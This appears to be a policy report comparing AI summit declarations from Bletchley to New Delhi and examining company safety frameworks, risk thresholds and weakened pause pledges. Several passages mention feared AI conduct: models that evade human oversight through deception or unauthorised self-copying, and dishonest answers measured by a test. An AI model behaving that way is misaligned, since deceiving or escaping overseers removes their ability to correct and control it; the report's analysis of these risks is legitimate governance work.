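The table compares the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The last column lists countries that endorsed the Bletchley text but not the later one.

| Summit | Severe dangers named | What governments agreed to do | Endorsers | Bletchley countries missing |
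|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Study the risks together; write their own risk-based policies; support safety research | 28 countries and the EU at the time | – |
| Seoul | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight or copy themselves | Work on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit; share testing methods | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China, Ireland |
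| Paris | None | Widen access to AI; study its effects on energy and jobs; support the UN's dialogue | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
| New Delhi | None | Take note of voluntary projects on access, skills, science and energy | 90 countries, the EU and the UN's farm development fund | Nigeria, Türkiye |

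At Bletchley Park, governments as different as those of China, Kenya and the United States accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They also listed more familiar problems, such as bias and threats to privacy, and wanted to help developing countries build their own AI skills. The declaration committed them to little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but each would write its own policies, which could vary with "national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous abilities, but set no deadline.

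Of the four summits, Seoul produced the most specific text, a statement by ministers. It also produced a shorter, more general one, the Seoul Declaration, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted on the first day. The ministers described models that could "meaningfully assist" non-state groups in making chemical or biological weapons, or could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry's copy of the statement. Scientists at the Venice dialogue asked for something similar four months later.

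China endorsed neither of the Seoul texts. The leaders' text included a pledge to promote "democratic values", which China would probably not have accepted, but the ministers' statement did not. China's absence from the ministers' statement matters more, because the thresholds would have mattered most if both leading AI countries had used them.

The thresholds then disappeared from the declarations. The Paris signatories praised the first two summits and noted companies' "voluntary commitments", but they neither adopted thresholds nor explained what had become of the plan. Instead they wrote about digital divides, market concentration, jobs and AI's energy use. Their only specific remark about harm concerned "information integrity", meaning whether people can trust what they read and see.

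The New Delhi declaration goes further in the same direction. Governments wrote that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remained important, but did not name any. They welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that countries can use voluntarily. Unlike the three earlier texts, the declaration does not mention human rights.

The declaration's endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. Getting them all to endorse one text is an achievement for Indian diplomacy, but it also reflects how little the text requires. If a government can endorse a declaration without changing any of its plans, its rivals have little reason to expect restraint from it.

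### Why the United States and Britain stayed out in Paris

The American government gave no official explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement, as the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted. The best evidence of its thinking is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry, and that restricting AI would unfairly protect established companies. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the United States still wanted partners, but under international rules that helped people create AI.

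Several parts of the Paris statement conflict with that position. Signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, and most of the largest AI companies are American. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on governing AI and called for reflection on gender equality and sustainable development. Vance did not name any of these phrases as the obstacle, so their link to the US refusal to sign is an inference.

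Britain explained why it did not sign, though its explanation is harder to follow. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office had given the same reasons at the time and denied following Washington, with a spokesman saying, "This isn't about the US" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*). Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

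The complaint about security has some basis. A footnote in the 7 February draft limited the statement to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits, and the signatories did not discuss terrorists or hostile states using civil models. Still, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with.

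A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on global governance and no more detail on national security. The official reasons therefore cannot fully explain Britain's earlier refusal, unless the government had lowered its expectations. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which fits the suspicion that it did not want to stand apart from Washington. But two summits are too few to prove that, and most American allies endorsed both texts.

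### What the United States did in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation, with senior officials from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In a speech as blunt as Vance's, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's new dialogue, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and he called climate and equity ideological obsessions. He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and leaves developing countries out of the AI economy.

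Much of the rest was a sales offer. Kratsios spoke of "sovereignty", a word many of the other delegations also used, and defined it as owning and using the best technology for one's own people. No country could realistically build everything itself, he said, so governments should buy American chips, computing services and models, and adapt them to local languages and needs. He announced help for buyers:

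- financing programmes from several American agencies and a new World Bank fund
- a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in American export packages
- volunteers with technical skills, sent through the Peace Corps, to help public services use AI
- work on industry-led standards for AI agents

The United States then endorsed the declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an article by people who attended, published by the Washington research institute Brookings, describes this as a possible opening for voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That reading is reasonable, but a more cautious one is better. Kratsios had just told other countries that putting their people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and the New Delhi text required nothing of his government.

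Differences between the Paris and New Delhi declarations may explain why the United States signed the second better than any change in the US position. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN, market concentration or gender equality, and it includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". India may have had its own reasons for leaving those subjects out. The declaration is the first since Bletchley Park that both the United States and China have signed. China was missing from the Seoul declaration and the United States from the Paris one.

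### From safety to access

The summits' names changed with their subject, from safety at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Kratsios welcomed this but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic". The change appears to go deeper than the names, since the last two declarations omit all the severe dangers that governments named in the first two.

Critics think the series has lost its purpose. TIME noted in its report from New Delhi that governments first met to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI. Other forums already dealt with development, trade and digital skills, but few brought ministers together with frontier developers to discuss models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The declarations have also become vaguer as the danger has grown. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026)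 summarises a UN scientific panel's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, and that reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports criticism that the New Delhi text was too generic to protect the public.

Supporters of the change answer that a safety agenda written by a few rich countries never represented everyone else. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. They worry about paying for computing power, models that work badly in their languages, and depending on foreign companies that can raise prices or cut them off. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and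 some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that the world would benefit if people stopped seeing AI only as a race between two countries, and that India rejected that view most confidently.

Participation has widened. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley text, seven the Paris one and twelve the New Delhi one. The 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text contain well over half of the world's people, but they are fewer than half of the UN's 193 members, and more than 40 African states did not endorse it.

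The new subjects had already come up at Bletchley Park, where, according to Cuéllar, delegates disagreed about how broad the agenda should be. Some wanted it to include bias, disinformation and job losses, and others wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. Safety was still discussed in New Delhi, where Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report and panels considered how to test models that had become too capable for the existing tests. These discussions were useful to the participants, but governments did not have to endorse anything said in them.

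The hosts' choices and the change of government in Washington probably did more than the wider membership to remove the dangers from the texts. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all endorsed the passage on catastrophic harm in 2023, alongside a promise to help developing countries build AI skills, so wider membership alone does not explain the change. France and India both wanted investment, and India also wanted a long list of endorsers. From January 2025, any host that wanted the American signature had to write for an administration that disliked the word "safety".

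Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on the declaration's purpose. A limit on dangerous models would need the agreement of the few governments that have frontier developers on their territory, and dozens of other signatures could not replace theirs. The long list of signatories is an advantage for spreading useful tools. But Nolan found that some who had hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle-sized countries more influence over AI left with mixed feelings, so the new agenda has not yet been shown to achieve even its own aims.

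### What governments told the UN

The UN's 2026 consultation gives some evidence of what governments want. Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners which subjects mattered most, and received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most of the other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means giving a country the skills, data, computing power and institutions it needs to use and govern AI.

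Respondents could choose up to four themes that reflected their priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", a phrase that the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reproduced in its reply. The list included "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", human rights, human oversight and open-source software. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, so the ranking does not show that governments think safety unimportant. Some may have chosen themes they could act on themselves. For example, a health ministry in a small country can train its staff to use AI, but it can't make an American or Chinese company test a model.

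The respondents also chose whether to take part, and campaign groups that write to the UN about AI are likely to be worried about it. Even so, the result helps explain the New Delhi declaration. When a host needs the support of as many governments as possible, more of them will ask for training and computing power than for thresholds. If only governments are present when the final wording is settled, safety loses its largest group of supporters.

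### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington in 2026

Governments also set up rival forums on AI in the summer of 2026. The most open is the UN's Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part in its first meeting, on 6 and 7 July, but La Télé's lower count suggests that some did not attend.

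The Dialogue gives its members a chance to be heard and a common set of facts. Small states that no summit host has invited have a right to speak there. The UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members come from every region, presented its first report to the meeting. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global system of governance and new controls on autonomous weapons. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about growth and adoption.

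Opinions of the first session are mixed. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* credits it with bringing "much-needed attention" to risks and inequalities amid the excitement about development. At a closed dialogue Tanner and colleagues held under the Chatham House Rule later in July, several participants took an optimistic view of the session, and more than one called it the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

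Ten days after the UN meeting, China hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which ran from 17 to 20 July and included more than 140 forums, 300 product launches and a high-level meeting on global governance. There, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization at the same conference a year earlier, and President Xi Jinping had promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies.

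Chinese officials describe WAICO, which has a headquarters planned for Shanghai, as a platform for deepening cooperation between countries on innovation. The attraction for poorer members is likely to be access to Chinese models, equipment and training. At the conference, China's state planning commission also released a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing power, open technology and security. A signed founding agreement is a firmer start than any summit declaration, but it does not yet give the organisation staff, money or rules.

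The American alternative, Pax Silica, deals with the physical supply chain for AI, from rare earths to semiconductors. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. A larger group of 35 countries, including the United States, signed a joint statement in favour of growth through AI.

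Partners get closer ties to the American technology industry and may eventually get faster deliveries. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. It wants a system that checks where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can pass through customs more quickly. The trial will take place in Panama's ports, and other partners could join if it works. The sums are small compared with the $200 billion that companies promised in New Delhi, but a customs system, unlike a declaration, would give members something to use.

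Tanner and colleagues see a widening divide between the United States and China at these events. China wants an organisation headquartered in China, while the United States rejects global governance and is building a group around American technology. Once a country has trained its engineers on one side's chips and software, switching to the other's is expensive. The two sets of partners could also develop separate standards, so a safety test accepted in one would count for little in the other.

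Having two groups may also have advantages. A government that receives offers from both can bargain for better terms, and each group may bring AI to places the other would not reach. Neither group prevents its members from attending the UN's Dialogue or the next summit. Technical cooperation also continues across the divide. At AI for Good in July, the Chinese state institute CAICT invited organisations from every country to pool their methods for evaluating models. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' dialogue thought views of the risks were converging across forums, partly because the UN panel and Bengio's report describe similar dangers.

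On balance, WAICO and Pax Silica increase cooperation within each camp and make cooperation between the camps harder. Neither has yet produced an agreement on testing or limiting the most dangerous models, a subject that requires both Washington and Beijing to take part. Apart from direct meetings, the two governments still discuss AI governance together mainly at the UN and in the summit series. The summit series is the only one of the two where both have endorsed a dedicated AI declaration since Trump returned to office.

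### Plans for Geneva

The Swiss government outlined its June 2027 summit on 12 August 2026, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). People outside government can contribute through the Road to Geneva consultations before officials settle the wording. If Switzerland follows India's timetable, the text will be nearly final about nine days before the leaders adopt it, so proposals first made on the opening day will be too late.

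Officials will also be working on the UN's session in New York in May. They could use it to find out which ideas have support and put those in the Geneva draft, or they could spend both meetings repeating the same general principles.

Switzerland could resume work left unfinished at the Seoul summit by asking governments to specify which model capabilities would be too dangerous to release without safeguards. The United States would almost certainly refuse a binding rule, but its response to a voluntary text naming biological weapons and cyberattacks would show whether it objects only to binding rules or to any discussion of the dangers.

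## How summits obtain promises from AI companies

Governments left thresholds for severe risk out of their declarations after the Seoul summit in May 2024, but 16 companies had promised at that summit to set their own. Companies can make such promises without a summit. Anthropic published rules for pausing its own development in September 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar documents by the Seoul summit. Nine other companies produced theirs later.

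### What a summit adds

A company can easily postpone a safety policy if nobody is waiting for it. At the Seoul summit, the companies agreed to publish theirs by the Paris summit, so journalists and campaigners knew when to check. Signing together also reduces the competitive disadvantage of making a promise. If a developer's main competitors sign the same text on the same day, it has some reason to expect caution from them too. That could change its decision in a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do.

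Companies also want things from the host government, which writes laws, buys AI services and decides who appears beside the prime minister. A company that signs can argue that regulation is less urgent and avoid the risk of looking reckless to the people who could regulate it. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, said the Seoul agreement demonstrated "the value of focused international Safety Summits". This is weak evidence at best, because a participant quoted in the host's press release is unlikely to criticise the summit.

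Governments can also get promises outside summits. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven American companies to make voluntary commitments on safety, and nine more joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well all 16 had kept them. The top six, each with at least 66%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and early signatories generally did better than late ones. The study attributes this to the early signatories' business practices, which already fitted the commitments better, and the same may be true of companies that sign at a summit. Almost all the White House signatories were American, whereas companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also made commitments at the Seoul summit.

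### Testing before release

The first company promise in the summit series concerned outside testing. At Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, agreed on a statement about the next generation of models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of working together on tests for risks to national security, safety and society, and accepted that these tests should take place before and after release. The governments planned to build up their own testing capacity and share results where they safely could.

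Nobody promised in that text to hand over a model. It did not specify when testers would get access, how long they would have, or whether a company would wait for their results. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the British government described the outcome more boldly, welcoming commitments from companies to work with its new AI Safety Institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

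Six months after those commitments, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to give the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By then Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released major new models.

Access improved later that year. The British and American institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 model before their release, after both companies had signed formal agreements with the American institute. The Bletchley statement probably helped by giving the institutes a public promise they could cite. Britain also launched its institute as its contribution to the plan, which mattered because an offer of access would have been of little use without trained testers.

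Testing that ends just before a model's public release comes too late to prevent accidents while the developer is using the model internally. A model that writes code for its own developer, for example, could cause an accident before the public sees it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers on their safety practices, notes that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing and internal use were related.

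### The Seoul commitments

The companies in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their most capable models. Nine of the original 16 signatories were American, and the others came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, France and China. Four more companies had joined by the end of 2025. The British government added names to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

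The table is based on a count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. An asterisk marks companies that joined after the summit.

| Country | Signatories with a published framework, December 2025 | Signatories without one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA*, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
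| China | None | 01.AI*, MiniMax*, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Paragraph | What companies promised | What each company decides for itself |
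|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When to test during training, and how much weight to give outside testers |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain them with examples | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards are strong enough |
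| IV | To plan what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it | Whether the remaining risk is below the threshold |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | How much to spend |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Whether anyone independent oversees the work |
| VII | To tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, and governments more where appropriate | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
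| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Whether outsiders take part |

Paragraphs II and IV depend on each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls rules of this kind "if-then commitments". For example, a company might decide that if a model could guide someone without scientific training through making a dangerous virus, it will release the model only with filters that reliably block such help. If no filter works well enough, paragraph IV bars the company from releasing the model.

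Many companies have chosen a similar threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that published frameworks typically define the threshold, with slight variations, by whether a model, compared with other resources, significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. The most direct way to find out would be a trial in which some novices use the model and others use only a search engine. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model that its experts assessed.

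Thresholds like this are based on what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that capabilities are currently easier to measure than the likelihood of harm, but that a threshold based on capability alone may not account for how people will use a system after release. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it and remove the safeguards than if it runs only on the developer's computers.

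The signatories could change their approach as the science developed, but they had to tell the public when they did so and why. This made the agreement easier to sign, but it also allowed a company to weaken a promise later without breaking the agreement, as long as it publicly explained the change.

### Did companies publish what they promised?

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories against the Paris deadline. According to the ITU report's summary, the group's tracker found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) also graded the companies and gave six an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, so even companies that had published everything required had not necessarily published strong frameworks. The project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all companies,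 including OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one small group's judgement, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

Most of the companies that missed the deadline did not publish a framework afterwards either. As the first table shows, six of the original signatories and two that joined later still had no published framework in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but that companies elsewhere had not either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as having signed but not published a framework.

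Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the timing of the other nine is good evidence that the summit mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or on the day the Paris summit opened. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, had published none by mid-2026, but this comparison is only suggestive because Chinese companies work under different rules. European officials were also drafting a code under which companies would soon be asked for similar documents. The Seoul summit probably led several companies to publish their frameworks at least six months earlier than they otherwise would have, and it may be the only reason some of the smaller companies wrote one.

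### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped write G42's framework.

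AI companies' low scores are not surprising, since nuclear power companies had decades to develop their rules. A fairer benchmark is the best existing practice among AI companies. A company that matched it on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments was supposed to settle. Without a clear limit, a company can follow its own procedure and still release a dangerous model.

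Stelling and colleagues graded the documents, not the companies' conduct. Under their criteria, a careless company that promised a lot could outscore a careful one with a brief framework. Whether a company will act on a threshold will become clear only when a model reaches it.

### One threshold and the release of Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft had specific capability thresholds, as paragraph II of the commitments required. In July, xAI released its model Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues report that the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and that xAI released it without the usual document on its capabilities and risks, despite having committed to share its test results. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

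This does not prove that xAI broke paragraph IV. The draft was meant for future models not yet in development, and a company may release a model that reaches a threshold if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. But outsiders could not check whether xAI's safeguards did so, because xAI had not published the results. A threshold gives rivals no reason to expect caution from a company that removes it soon after its own model crosses it.

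xAI later removed another numerical limit. Its December 2025 framework allowed a model's release only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which was already a lenient limit. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security".

Anthropic offers a better example of a threshold affecting a release. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the rule behind this decision dated from 2023, so Anthropic would probably have taken the same precautions without the Seoul summit.

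### How companies loosened the promise to stop

Anthropic's promise to stop has also become weaker. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Five months after the Seoul summit, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. By 2025, its framework again included a promise to pause training, this time until its security was good enough for the model.

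In February 2026 Anthropic made its promise to delay highly capable models depend on its competitors' progress. It would delay a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a similar one, and would stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The company said it wanted to make unilateral promises it could realistically keep, and that the whole industry had to deal with some risks together. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up.

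Anthropic's reasoning fits the stag hunt, in which the only cautious developer gets the worst result. A conditional promise can still help if each company can see what the others are doing. But if every developer waits for clear evidence of restraint from the rest, none will stop first. An expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges.

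Meta had promised not to release a model that its tests placed in the "high" risk category. It later openly announced that it would release such a model if safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level. The new promise is arguably closer to paragraph IV, which requires a company to stop only if safeguards are inadequate.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions that seven companies made to their frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

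The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes. Companies published some account of eight revisions, but in 64% of cases a reader could not tell from the account exactly what had changed. If a mention of the general subject is enough, the figure falls to 30%. For example, OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling government access for testing its models, leaving only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and did not mention this in its list of changes. xAI published no account of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed.

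On the strict count, companies failed to identify 70% of changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This gap is weak evidence that companies were hiding bad news, because it almost disappears on the generous count. People who draft a new policy may also just be more eager to describe what they have added. Zhu relied on Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. The findings on whether changes weakened or strengthened promises are better supported than those on how many changes companies failed to identify, because different models agreed closely on the direction of the changes.

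### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these offers depended on several well-funded companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on the same terms, which others could verify. Nobody offered to go first, and the proposals did not settle what would start or end a pause.

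Companies that agreed on such a pause among themselves could break competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar ban. When competitors agree to delay products, customers have less choice, whatever the motive.

Citing safety does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. An AI company that defended a pause by saying that competition makes everyone careless would be making a similar argument. It is uncertain how a court would respond, especially if the evidence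 of danger were strong.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of rivals who coordinate on safety or pollution. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology. AI companies could likewise agree on a weak safety standard to avoid the cost of a stronger one. Before a meeting, company lawyers may therefore tell staff not to discuss release dates, prices or plans for future models.

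The Seoul commitments avoid much of this problem. Each company made its promise publicly, at the invitation of two governments, and then set its own thresholds. The companies did not agree to hold back releases until a set date or to limit the size of their models. They can also share methods for testing models with much less legal risk, because a better test for dangerous abilities does not stop anyone from competing. But the commitments leave out the joint restraint that would help most in a race.

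An agreement between companies can break competition law even if a host government invited them to the talks. In 2019 four carmakers reached a voluntary deal with California on stricter emissions standards, and the US Justice Department opened a competition investigation into it, which it dropped after a few months. If the department could investigate a deal with an American state, it could also investigate one made at a summit in Geneva. The Swiss government cannot exempt American companies from American law, and they would remain subject to European law even if Washington gave them an exemption.

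Governments with authority over the companies have more options. They can require every developer by law to meet the same standard, so that companies no longer need an agreement among themselves. Competition authorities can also say in advance whether they would challenge a proposed agreement. The US Defense Production Act gives companies a defence under competition law for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. European law allows certain agreements that improve products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the agreement does not eliminate competition.

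To pause AI development worldwide, companies would need either permission under competition law to coordinate or a legal duty to stop, in each major market. A summit could bring together the governments able to provide either. Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement among companies, but it doesn't prevent governments from limiting AI development.

### Promises in China and New Delhi

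Chinese companies have made promises at home too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT, a state research institute. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can do.

These promises resemble parts of the Seoul text, but they don't oblige companies to publish thresholds or to stop if a risk is too great. They do cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which signed in Seoul. A Chinese company may find it easier to sign a text from an institute close to its own regulator than one from the British government. The regulator can then ask the company about the promise in private, but foreign rivals learn little about whether the company kept it.

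The Indian government asked companies for different commitments at the New Delhi summit. The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced them on 19 February 2026 and called them a "significant outcome" of the summit, according to The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). The signatories included leading global developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket. They promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, help governments make policy on jobs and other matters, and test models in more languages and local settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

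Neither promise requires a company to hold back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published research on how people use their systems, so the first promise required little new work from them. The second could be more useful, including for safety. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has barely tested, and a company working on Hindi or Tamil for commercial reasons may find such faults.

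Companies gave each host roughly what it asked for. Britain and South Korea wanted rules for severe risks and got frameworks, while India wanted data and better service for its languages. The promises made to India may well be easier to keep, but even if companies kept most of them, that would not show how they handle the most dangerous models.

### What the promises add now that there are laws

No law required a safety framework when the companies signed in Seoul, but two sets of rules now do. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework and report any update within five business days. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large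 developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new version with a justification.

California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Zhu's figures don't show this effect so far. In revisions made before California's law took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. But there have been too few revisions to settle the matter.

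Much like paragraph IV, the EU code requires companies that follow it to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit with wording close to the code's. xAI's new document, written with regulators in mind, is less specific than the voluntary one it replaced. Anthropic now keeps a voluntary policy and a separate framework for legal compliance, and has moved some of its promises on security audits from the policy to the framework.

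European and Californian rules were already in force when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place, so that description is a little too pessimistic. But the EU code's coverage is uneven. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. Mistral may have given European officials an unpublished framework.

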